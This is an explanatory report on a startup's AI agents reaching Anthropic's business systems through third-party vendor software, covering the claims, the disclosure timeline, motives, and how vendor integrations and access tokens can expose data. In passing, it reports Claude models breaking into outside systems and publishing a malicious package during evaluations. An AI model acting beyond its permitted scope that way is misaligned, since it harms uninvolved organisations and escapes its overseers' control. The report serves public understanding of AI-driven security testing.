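# How AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems in October 2026

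## What happened and how it became public

In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup a few months old, told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems. Both companies said the agents got in through software from Anthropic's outside vendors, not through Claude. Cathedral said its agents took less than 12 hours to find the way in. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had gained access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It denied that they had reached its models or its users' conversations, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of the program that covered the test. The Washington Post made the episode public on October 26 with an article about a draft of Cathedral's report, and Yildirim (2026) reported the main points the same morning in *Former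 DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*.

Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral. The company builds offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military, according to *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* (Constantin, 2026).

### The terms

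An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans a series of actions and carries them out using software tools, with little human direction. While a chatbot waits for a new question after each answer, an agent told to look for weaknesses in a web application can load a page, send a request, use the response to choose its next request, and continue for hours without supervision.

The aim of a search like Cathedral's is to find a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that allows something its owner did not intend. It may be a programming mistake deep in the code, or simply a sharing option that somebody forgot to switch off.

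Business systems are the software a company uses for sales, personnel, IT administration and internal messages, as distinct from the products it builds. Most are third-party software, which an outside vendor makes and often runs. Slack, the workplace chat service mentioned in Cathedral's findings, is one example, though nobody has said publicly that any of the flaws were in Slack.

Anthropic's products are its Claude models. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes weights as a company's most sensitive AI asset, so a break-in that reached them would have been a far bigger story than one that reached the sales department.

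Anthropic had invited outsiders to try to get into its systems, within limits. Companies often do this because they would rather learn about a flaw from a researcher than from an attacker. A vulnerability disclosure program is a company's published terms for outsiders to test its systems and report what they find. If the company pays for valid reports, the program is also called a bug bounty. Yildirim describes Anthropic's program as one that rewards researchers, which makes it a bug bounty, while Chowdhary calls it a vulnerability disclosure program.

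### The order of events

Neither company has given public dates for the test itself. The order of events is public, but for most steps only one of the companies is the source.

According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying to break directly into software that Anthropic makes itself, then turned to the third-party tools when that failed. Both Yildirim and Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, relay this account, and neither reports a reply from Cathedral. It is unclear whether people or agents made those first attempts.

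The account of the successful search comes from Cathedral. The fullest retelling of the Post's article is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), published in Chinese by 凤凰网, a large Chinese news portal. It reports that Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bounty program and, in less than 12 hours, had paths to meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

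Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Cathedral says it disclosed its findings through the testing program earlier in October and notified the vendors whose software its agents had exploited.

The Post's article followed on October 26. Gizmodo published Yildirim's summary at 11:00 that morning, New York time, and Techreport published Chowdhary's later the same day. On October 28, Futurism published Tangermann's piece, Le Monde Informatique published *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* in French, and the trade site eSecurity Planet published *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The article in 凤凰网 appeared on October 29.

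Two of these articles give the wrong date for when Anthropic learned of the findings. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral disclosed the exercise on October 26, which is the day the newspaper published. 凤凰网 first says that Cathedral told Anthropic on October 29, the day of its own article. That article went online at 11:15 in the morning in Beijing, when it was still the evening of October 28 in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Further down, the same article says Cathedral disclosed the findings "earlier this month", which must be right. By the time the Post went to press, Anthropic had already disabled the affected software, waited for the vendors to confirm their repairs and switched it back on. It could hardly have done all that if it had first heard of the problem that morning.

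The difference in dates matters because if Cathedral had told Anthropic and the public on the same day, it would have published a way into a company's systems before anyone could close it, which is one of the worst things a security researcher can do. According to the better-supported dates, it told Anthropic and the vendors first.

### One article about one draft

Nearly everything public about the episode comes from one newspaper article about an unpublished document. Yildirim asked Anthropic for comment and got no immediate answer, and Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment to the press. The later articles therefore add explanation and opinion but very little new reporting. Six outlets repeat the 12-hour figure, but the repetition does not independently confirm it. Le Monde Informatique's article mentions Cathedral's preliminary report, but the link on those words leads to a news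 story on the business site Quartz.

Outside the two companies, the Post's reporters have seen the draft, as has Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, whom the newspaper asked to review it. According to 凤凰网, Stamos said the researchers had found significant problems. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said the report had also circulated inside the government. Stamos's assessment lends the findings some support because he is a named specialist who works for neither company. But while a reviewer without access to the logs can judge whether the findings are serious and plausible, it is hard for them to judge how long a search took or how much of it a human steered.

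Four accounts of the same draft also differ on whether Cathedral read the salary data and the Slack messages or only showed that it could. Yildirim writes that the agents found "paths to" this information. Le Monde Informatique describes it as potentially accessible. Chowdhary writes that the agents reached it once they were inside, and 凤凰网 lists it as data that Cathedral accessed. Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, which implies that it looked at something, but no outlet quotes the sentence from the draft that would show how much.

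By early December 2026 there was still no sign of a final report. All the news coverage dated from October, and no vendor's name or CVE number (the security industry's identifier for a known flaw) had come out. The lack of a CVE number proves little, because a vendor that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, and often no number follows. But without those details, other companies that have read that ordinary business software let someone into Anthropic cannot check whether they use the same products.

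### Who vouches for what

The main facts differ a good deal in how much stands behind them.

| Point | Who vouches for it | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral got into part of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems | Both companies | Yildirim |
| The way in was third-party business software | Both companies | 凤凰网 |
| The test took place under Anthropic's program for outside researchers | Both, though Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules | Yildirim |
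| AI agents found the access paths in under 12 hours | Cathedral | Yildirim |
| Cathedral notified the vendors | Cathedral | Le Monde Informatique |
| Several days of direct attempts failed first | Anthropic | Tangermann |
| Users' conversations, source code and model weights stayed out of reach | Anthropic | Chowdhary |
| There is no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws | Anthropic | Tangermann |
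| The vendors, the flaws, the AI model behind the agents, the number of records, the share of human work | Neither company has disclosed these | |

The claim that made the headlines, that AI agents did this and did it fast, comes only from Cathedral. In the statements the outlets report, Anthropic refers to Cathedral's "researchers" and "activity". It has not publicly confirmed or disputed that agents did the searching, and it might not be able to tell from its logs, because a request from an agent can look much like one from a person running a script.

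Some claims made by only one side are more credible than others. Only Anthropic says that the model weights stayed out of reach, and it has an interest in saying so. But Cathedral would gain from announcing that it had reached the weights, and no account of its draft includes that claim, which makes Anthropic's statement easier to believe. The same reasoning gives some support to Anthropic's account of the failed first days, but less, because Cathedral may have preferred not to discuss them.

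The undisclosed details limit what anyone can conclude. Without the number of records, "access" could mean a few test lookups or a whole directory. The flaws might have been subtle, which would make finding them in half a day impressive, or they might have been obvious enough for a competent person to find in an afternoon. And without an account of what humans contributed, readers can't tell whether the agents worked out for themselves that the vendors' software was an easier target or whether someone at Cathedral directed them to it.

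### What the 12 hours measure

In the more careful versions of Cathedral's claim, the 12-hour figure is the time its agents took to find paths to sensitive information. Three accounts go further than the record supports. According to Abdullahi's headline, agents "breached" Anthropic's systems "in 12 hours". Tangermann wrote that they exploited the flaws and got at the data, "all in less than 12 hours". Yildirim's article is careful in its body but has a line under its headline about agents taking less than 12 hours to "hack into" Anthropic.

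The 12-hour figure covers less of the work than the headlines suggest. It leaves out the several days that Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent on failed attempts. Le Monde Informatique is the only outlet to state that the 12 hours cover the successful phase of the search and not all the attempts. If "several days" means three consecutive days, the 12 hours were about a seventh of the whole effort. The figure also seems to include only the time until the agents found a path. Cathedral has not said publicly how much longer it took to follow one, see what was there and confirm that the access was real.

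The amount of work done in twelve hours depends on how many agents were running at once, and the public accounts don't include that number. They also don't specify whether the twelve hours include the time people spent preparing the agents and choosing their targets.

The word "breached" can mislead, because most readers take it to mean that someone broke in without permission. Cathedral was testing under a program that invites outside research, and it reported what it found. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. But the researchers did get in, as Anthropic confirms, and no outlet reports that Anthropic lent Cathedral an account or lowered a defense to help the test.

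The short figure is still useful. The failed days matter when judging how hard it was to get into Anthropic starting from nothing. They matter much less for later attackers, because anyone who has read the news can skip Anthropic's own software and go straight to the vendors. About 12 hours might be a fair first guess for how long that would take, at least against a company whose vendors have not yet fixed their flaws. But that guess would rest on one search against one company, timed by the startup that sells the tools.

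## Why Cathedral tested Anthropic and what it concluded

Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems to draw attention to security problems at the leading US AI developers, according to unnamed people in a Washington Post account relayed by 凤凰网. No outlet quotes Cathedral on its motive. The reason is believable but probably not the only one, because Cathedral sells the kind of capability it used in the test. Its draft report also uses the test of one company to draw a lesson for every company in America, not just AI developers.

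### The company

Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein founded Cathedral after working at DOGE. Kliger was also the Pentagon's chief data officer until earlier in 2026. *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (Croft, 2026) reports that others on the team had worked at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, and at other agencies. Some observers in the article attributed investors' keen interest to the team's government experience.

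In July 2026 Cathedral raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the funding and took two board seats, which are held by Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire. Both men had supported Trump and DOGE. At the time Cathedral had not announced how it would do its work. It was seeking government contracts and a data center deal that would give it computing power for classified projects.

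An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral. Tangermann puts the number at "at least three". The outlets do not name the agencies. The official also said the administration was working with Cathedral to play through scenarios of conflict involving AI.

As the Pentagon's chief data officer, Kliger took part in official exercises on what would happen if a foreign power obtained research from Silicon Valley's leading AI labs, 凤凰网 reports. This makes Cathedral's stated reason for the test more credible, since at least one founder had worked on the problem before he had a product to sell. The worry is also common outside Cathedral. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

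### The argument of the draft report

The press accounts contain only fragments of the draft's reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the draft describes a serious disconnect between new attack capabilities and the defenses around America's most vulnerable technology. Yildirim quotes its conclusion: if flaws in everyday office software can open up a company as advanced as Anthropic, that "should be a wake-up call for every company in America". With the steps in between filled in, the argument looks like this:

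1. AI agents can now find ways into a company's systems quickly.
2. Ordinary business software has flaws that those agents can exploit.
3. Companies connect that software to sensitive data.
4. So even the most advanced companies are exposed.
5. Defenses are lagging behind attacks.

This is a strong argument, and it depends mostly on its first premise. Business software has long had flaws, but the cost of skilled labor protected many companies. Someone who can find an unknown flaw in a payroll tool is expensive, a company may use dozens of such tools, and few attackers would pay an expert to examine them all. If agents can do that work in hours, the protection disappears even though the software is no worse than before.

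An attacker can get into a company through a usable flaw in any one of its vendors' products, and the company usually cannot repair the vendors' code. Anthropic had to switch off the affected products and wait for fixes.

Anthropic builds some of the world's strongest AI models, has good reason to expect spies, and watches its systems closely enough that it flagged part of Cathedral's activity. Cathedral's agents still found a way in within less than 12 hours, so a hospital chain or a car parts maker has little reason to think it would do better.

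Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had already made part of this case. The month before the Post's article appeared, Coxon publicly accused the company of handling dangerous technology irresponsibly, citing among other things its reliance on conventional business software. So the view that an AI lab should not use the same office tools as everyone else does not depend on Cathedral's sales interests.

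### What one test can support

The test directly supports the two premises about business software. Both companies agree that the way in was through third-party products, which other companies also use, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic confirms that the systems held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. People can disagree about how sensitive this data is, but the software led to information that Anthropic did not mean to share.

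The premise about speed rests on one search that Cathedral timed itself. The more modest claim that AI can break into real companies at all has better evidence. For example, OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face during an evaluation (Fortune, 2026).

Cathedral's warning to other companies is harder to support. Anthropic's skill at building AI models does not make it equally good at managing its software vendors. Alex Stamos, the security chief who reviewed the draft for the Post, said that Anthropic could have done better at this, though he called the problem difficult. In Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), he also describes the risk of connecting outside applications to company systems as a huge problem for everybody. If everybody has the problem, the warning is fair. But if Anthropic handled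 it less well than it could have, a company with a less impressive product and a stricter IT department might have kept the agents out.

Cathedral has not published how many companies its agents have tried to get into. If they had tried ten and got into one, Cathedral could have written much the same report about that one.

Other incidents make it less likely that Anthropic was simply unlucky. Yildirim mentions a recent "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group on the chat platform Discord had gained access to Mythos, a tightly restricted Anthropic system, on the day of its debut. One member of the group was connected to an outside vendor of Anthropic's. That case involved insider access and a good deal of ingenuity, so it is at best loosely similar to the Cathedral case. All of these incidents happened at AI companies,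 which attract unusual attention from hackers, so they add little to what is known about the car parts maker.

The claim that defenses are lagging needs the most additional evidence, because it compares how fast agents find flaws with how fast companies and vendors close them. Establishing it would require measuring both rates at many companies over time. Cathedral's test is a single observation with mixed results. By Anthropic's account, its own software withstood several days of attempts, its monitoring noticed some of what Cathedral was doing, and it cut off the access the same day. However, a same-day response could still be too slow if agents can find what they want in half a day, and Anthropic says only that it flagged some of the activity.

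The best outside support for this premise in the coverage is a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, issued within days of Mythos being unveiled. Fortune's April article reports the alliance's view that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws so much that organizations could not keep up. The warning deserves attention, but it is not a measurement, so a reader can accept that ordinary software let Cathedral into part of a leading AI company and still be unsure whether defenders in general are losing ground.

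Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research, and that it has withheld the vendors' names for security reasons. Both policies are sensible, though Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules in other ways. If Cathedral was as restrained as it says and stopped as soon as it had shown that a path existed, its test cannot show how much data a thief would have taken. Any statement about the worst case is therefore an extrapolation. Cathedral could fill in some of the gaps by explaining what its agents did, but its spokesperson declined to comment.

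### What Cathedral stands to gain

According to 凤凰网, Cathedral offers AI security tools to the US government and businesses. A report that finds AI agents dangerous and every company exposed helps it sell to both. Anthropic says the test began with several days of failed attempts, and a report of only those would not have helped sales.

Cathedral also has a reason to want attention in Washington. Croft notes that the Defense Department makes certain former senior officials wait a year before they may lobby their old agencies for contracts. If that rule covers Kliger, he cannot lobby the Pentagon until some time in 2027. A report that officials pass around advertises the company without any lobbying. Cathedral benefits from that publicity, though there is no evidence that it wrote the draft to get it.

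The official who told the Post about Cathedral's federal contracts also expressed alarm at its findings. That alarm is weaker support for the findings than an outside endorsement would be, because it comes from a government that already pays Cathedral for security work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Yildirim, citing an earlier Reuters story, writes that Kliger was also reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic, but does not describe what Kliger did.

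The dispute is about what customers may do with Claude. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk" and blacklisting it from federal contracting.

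Anthropic challenged the designation in court and has so far lost the main case. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerns the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The majority held that the department had ample support for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

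On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. As of November 20 the full court had not decided whether to do so, and the September ruling stands until it acts. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that the court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

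Nothing public shows that the quarrel influenced Cathedral's choice of target. One could infer a connection because a former Pentagon official who had taken part in the quarrel started Cathedral, and the news that Cathedral had broken into Anthropic's systems came out two weeks after Anthropic asked the court for another hearing. But that inference has some weak points.

The break-in would do little for the Pentagon's legal case. The department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contract terms, and flaws in third-party sales software have no obvious bearing on that dispute. The administration also does not have a single view of Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described it in September as not entirely aligned on the company, so a person's ties to the administration do not show what they think of Anthropic.

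The government also has a practical reason to care about Anthropic's security. Toh and Mullins write that Claude was the first model of its kind on classified military networks, and they cite reports that the military has struggled to remove it from critical systems. Officials might want someone to test Anthropic's defenses whether they depend on Claude or want it removed.

### How much the motive matters

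Cathedral's interests are a good reason to be careful wherever the reader has to rely on its judgment or emphasis. It picked the target, and it chose to report the 12 hours of the successful search and to present flaws in office software as a cause for national alarm. A company with nothing to sell might have described the same test as a routine finding about vendor management and said more about what did not work.

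None of this is a reason to doubt that the agents gained access. Anthropic confirmed that they did, even though it had a strong interest in denying it. Even if Kliger had set out to embarrass the company, the agents would still have needed a real flaw to get in. Anthropic also reports that the vendors confirmed their repairs, and they would have had nothing to fix if Cathedral had made the flaws up.

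## How Anthropic responded and why it disputes the report

Anthropic disputes that the access was as serious as Cathedral claims, though it does not deny that Cathedral got into its systems. Much of Anthropic's argument is based on how it handled the episode. It gave its position in a public statement and in a spokesperson's remarks to the Washington Post.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic says its response began before Cathedral had reported anything, when its monitoring flagged some of the activity. Such monitoring uses software that reads logs, the records of who connected to a system and what they did, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Then, according to the spokesperson Tangermann quotes, "we shut off their access the same day."

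Anthropic also kept the affected software switched off until the vendors confirmed their repairs, 凤凰网 reports. This was probably the most disruptive step, since sales or recruiting staff presumably had to work without a tool they used every day. Anthropic has not said how long the software was off, but it was running again by October 26, so the repairs took less than four weeks if Cathedral reported the flaws that month, as it says.

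It is hard to tell from outside how thorough the fixes were. The usual way to check a fix is to try the same attack again, and no outlet reports whether Anthropic or Cathedral did that.

Anthropic also briefed federal officials. It has not publicly named the agencies or given a date, but it mentioned the briefing in its statement to the Post, so the government must have heard from the company before the public did. Officials had Cathedral's draft too, and the one official who has spoken to the press sounded much closer to Cathedral's view than to Anthropic's.

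The last part of Anthropic's account is a negative finding, that it has no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws.

### Anthropic's case

The strongest version of Anthropic's case starts from the fact that every large company relies on outside applications, some of which will have undiscovered flaws. A security team cannot prevent this, but it can keep the most valuable things outside those applications, watch for intruders and remove them quickly.

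Anthropic says that Cathedral's direct attacks failed and that the access that followed never extended to users' conversations, source code or model weights. If that is right, the most valuable assets stayed safe even though some outer defenses failed, which is how a company would want its security to work during a breach.

Anthropic's monitoring also looks respectable next to that of other organizations. In July the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. CyberScoop reported that two of the three had noticed nothing until they heard about it, while The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that none of them had noticed. Three organizations are a tiny sample, and they may have had much smaller security teams. Still, an organization that notices even part of an intrusion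 by itself is doing better than at least two of those three.

The sharpest disagreement is over national security. 凤凰网 reports that the official who spoke to the Post was shocked at how little time it took to get into a company that controls something close to nuclear-weapons material. The comparison helps explain why Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what its findings imply for national security. If anything at Anthropic resembles weapons material, it is the model weights, and nobody says Cathedral obtained those. Access to the company's business systems is embarrassing, but it is not the same as having the weights.

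Anthropic does treat AI hacking in general as a danger. Its *Security* page includes a September 10 report on people who had tried to use Claude for malicious activity. On October 8, the same month Cathedral reported its findings, Anthropic announced an "Anthropic Cyber Mission", a long-term commitment to securing widely used systems. The two companies seem to agree that AI is changing computer security, but they disagree about whether this test shows that the country is in danger.

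### How well the claims hold up

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity, but it has not said publicly which part. Several days of failed attacks on Anthropic's own software would probably have been easy to notice, because they would have sent a stream of odd requests to servers whose logs Anthropic controls. The successful part took place in software that vendors make and often run, where Anthropic may see much less. If the alerts came only from the failed attempts, the monitoring missed the part that succeeded.

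The phrase "the same day" is also ambiguous, because the spokesperson mentioned the alert and Cathedral's report in the same sentence, and the cutoff could have come on the day of either. Suppose the monitoring raised an alert on a Monday and Cathedral reported its findings that Thursday. If Anthropic cut off the access on Monday, it stopped the intrusion through its own monitoring and deserves a good deal of credit. If it did so on Thursday, it left the access open for three days after the alert and acted only once the intruder got in touch. That delay would be innocent if the security team had recognized a bounty hunter at work and let the test run, but Anthropic has not claimed that.

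Even the Monday version leaves out how long the access lasted. Estimating how much an intruder could have copied requires knowing the time between the first successful entry and the cutoff. Neither company has published when those two events happened, and Cathedral's 12-hour figure can't replace that information.

How much weight "no evidence" of other intruders carries depends on the records searched. If a system did not log a certain kind of access, or deleted its logs after a month, a search of those logs would find nothing even if somebody had been there. For software that a vendor runs, the vendor may hold the most useful logs. The affected products also have other customers, whose accounts Anthropic cannot check. Only the vendors can find out whether somebody used the flaws against those customers.

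Anthropic learned earlier in 2026 that a first search can miss incidents. To find the July incidents, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a Claude model had got into a real outside system, and it found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the company came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first scan, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

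The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to look, but it had at first missed one of the four, even though it was searching transcripts of its own models, which are probably better records than a vendor's access logs.

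Anthropic complained that Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done. Anthropic could hardly know that unless its own records, or a vendor's, showed more than Cathedral had reported, so the complaint lends some support to Anthropic's claims about the logs.

The attacks on Anthropic's own software failed, which is good news for Anthropic but weak evidence against the report. A startup tried for several days, and a foreign intelligence service could mount a much longer attack. More importantly, an attacker has no reason to care which company wrote the software they use to get in. Anthropic chose its vendors and decided what information their products could hold.

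The remaining charge, exaggeration, depends mainly on whether someone with access to the sales or HR software could have used it to reach something more dangerous. If Cathedral held back, as it says it did, it may have stopped before Anthropic's defenses would have stopped it. Anthropic could help answer the question by explaining how it separates its business systems from the systems that hold its models, but the statements relayed by news outlets include no such explanation.

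Anthropic currently has the stronger argument about the test itself, because no account of Cathedral's draft describes a route from the business software to a model. The official's worry that Chinese hackers may not be far behind is reasonable, but it concerns what a more determined intruder could do, which Cathedral did not test.

### How the public found out

The public learned of the access from the press, and Anthropic's confirmation first appeared in the Post's article, in a response to the newspaper. In early December, the company's security page still listed nothing between the October 8 Cyber Mission announcement and a December 2 joint statement on cryptography.

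The list also omits the September post about the fourth Claude incident, which appears in the research section of the site. Anthropic may therefore have published a statement about Cathedral that isn't listed, but none of the coverage cites one on Anthropic's site.

Anthropic's silence was reasonable at first. Companies do not usually announce every valid bug bounty report, and an announcement while the vendors were working on repairs could have tipped off attackers and put the vendors' other customers at risk. That security reason became much weaker once the vendors had confirmed their fixes and Anthropic had switched the software back on. Anthropic could then have described the episode in general terms without helping anyone break in.

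The systems held business contact details for customers and partners, and no outlet reports whether Anthropic told them about the incident.

### The stock market filing

Investors also had an interest in the matter, because Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time on October 26, the day the Post's article appeared. US law requires a company to submit a document like Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for such a sale to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Anthropic (2026) announced the filing the same day in a short notice that does not mention Cathedral. The omission means little, since the notice gives hardly more than the stock exchange, the ticker symbol and where to ask for a prospectus.

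A week later, on November 2, the company filed an amendment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says its main purpose was to update the financial statements. The amendment showed revenue of about $17 billion for July through September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic also added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

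The filing gave Anthropic a financial reason to describe the access as narrow, and Cathedral had a commercial reason to describe it as alarming. Rijo reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year. Those customers needed reassurance, as did the investors the company was about to ask for money.

US law limits how a company can promote itself while it is registering shares, so lawyers tend to be nervous about anything it publishes. This may also explain some of Anthropic's silence, but the company gave the Post a statement and could presumably have published the same words on its website. Nobody has shown that either Cathedral or Anthropic chose the date with the other's plans in mind.

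### What Anthropic disclosed in July and September

Anthropic was much more forthcoming in the summer about intrusions by its own models. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* a week later, on July 30.

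The news stories that day, such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), followed the company's own post. In October, Anthropic instead gave its account in response to a newspaper.

The July post was also detailed, and some of the details were embarrassing. Anthropic identified the Claude models involved and the partner that had helped run the tests. It disclosed that one model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and that another had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it took full responsibility. The company also suspended every cyber test that might be able to reach the public internet.

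If anything, Anthropic may have published too fast. The Record reports that one of the affected organizations had not yet heard from the company when the post went up, but CyberScoop reports that Anthropic notified the affected organizations earlier that week.

Anthropic's September 9 post corrected the one from July. Muncaster (2026) reported the news the next morning in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The incident was about eight months old by then, but Anthropic had only found it in August. The company explained why its first search had failed and said it had notified everyone affected. It also mentioned a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported while testing a Claude model, and said it planned to assess that one too.

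By comparison, Anthropic has released very little about Cathedral. The outlets relay a few sentences from the company, which don't give the date of the intrusion or the number of records, or explain what the monitoring missed. Because the company's account appeared in news articles, it has no page of its own to correct if it learns more, as it did in September.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. In the summer the victims were outsiders, and most or all of them didn't know anything had happened, so the company owed them an explanation. OpenAI had also just set an example that would have been awkward to ignore. The Claude models had got in through ordinary weaknesses such as bad passwords, so publishing the details gave attackers nothing new. In October the flaws were in products that other companies use, which is a decent reason not to name the vendors.

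That reason does not explain everything Anthropic has left out. The company could publish when the access began, when it ended and which activity set off the alerts without identifying any vendor. Those facts would do much to show whether its monitoring worked.

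## How third-party software gave a way in

凤凰网, citing the draft, reports that Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in software that Anthropic and many other companies use for administrative and sales work. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, wrote on X that Cathedral's approach relied on multiple third-party vulnerabilities. Neither company has named a vendor or described a flaw, so the public knows little else about the route.

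"Multiple" could mean several separate flaws, each giving access to one product, or a chain in which one flaw gave the agents what they needed to use the next. Fixing any one flaw would break a chain, but separate flaws would all have to be fixed to keep the agents out.

The accounts also differ slightly on which products had the flaws. 凤凰网 and Europa Press mention administrative and sales software. Chowdhary adds HR and IT tools, perhaps confusing the flawed products with the sales, HR and IT systems that Anthropic says Cathedral reached. "Administrative" could easily cover HR and IT, in which case the accounts agree. If it doesn't, the agents must have moved from one kind of product into another.

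The best hint about how the agents got in comes from Alex Stamos, the security chief who reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. He talked about the risk of connecting outside applications to a company's systems, so such connections probably played some part in what he had read, though he may have been speaking generally. Attackers can reach a company through its business software in a few well-understood ways, and nobody has said publicly which of them Cathedral's agents used.

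### From a vendor's flaw to a customer's data

Vendors of business software usually run it on their own servers, and their customers' employees open it in a browser. A customer's records therefore sit with the vendor, often in the same database as those of thousands of other customers. To keep them apart, the vendor's code should check on every request that the person asking works for the company that owns the record. A large product handles requests in hundreds of places, and if a programmer forgets the check in one of them, anyone with a trial account may be able to access every customer's records.

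An intruder who uses a flaw like this never touches the customer's own network, so even excellent firewalls and careful staff won't help.

On its own, a missing check of this kind exposes only the data that the vendor stores. The damage can spread to other products through integrations, which are standing connections that let one application read or change data in another. Companies set them up so that salespeople, for example, don't have to copy the notes from every call into the customer database by hand.

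The customer database needs a way to recognize an application that connects to it. Sharing an employee's password with the application would be unwise, so the employee logs in once and approves the connection. The database then issues an access token, a digital credential that lets the application act on the account without a password. The token works a bit like a hotel key card, which a guest gets by showing identification once and which then opens the door for whoever holds it.

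Someone with a stolen token usually needs neither the employee's password nor the login code sent to the employee's phone, because the employee already passed those checks when approving the connection. Many tokens also renew automatically, so a connection that somebody approved in 2023 for a two-week trial may still work today.

The vendor has to store its customers' tokens, which makes it a more attractive target than most of the customers are. Someone who breaks into its token store may get into the connected accounts of all its customers, instead of getting only the data of one.

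What an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on its permissions, which are often broader than necessary. Vendors tend to request wide access at the start because a new feature may need it later and asking again annoys people. The employee who approves the connection wants to get back to work and may not read the list of permissions closely. If that employee is an administrator, a single approval can grant those permissions for everyone in the company.

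An intruder can also get further than these permissions allow. People paste passwords into chat messages and put links to private documents in customer records, so someone with access to one application can often get into another, even when the two aren't connected.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company of 500 people buys a tool that records and transcribes meetings. The tool reads employees' calendars so it can join their meetings, posts summaries in the company's chat system, and adds notes from customer calls to the sales records. An administrator set up all three connections in one afternoon and approved all the access the vendor requested.

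| Connection | What the task requires | What the administrator approved |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars | Reading the time and link of meetings the tool should join | Reading every entry in all 500 calendars |
| Messages | Posting in a few chosen channels | Reading and posting in every channel |
| Sales records | Adding a note to a customer's record | Reading and changing every customer's record |

Now suppose a flaw in the page that displays transcripts lets a stranger open any customer's transcripts. The stranger reads the company's transcripts, including one of a meeting where two managers discuss how much to offer a job candidate. Salary information has leaked, even though the company never connected its HR system to the tool.

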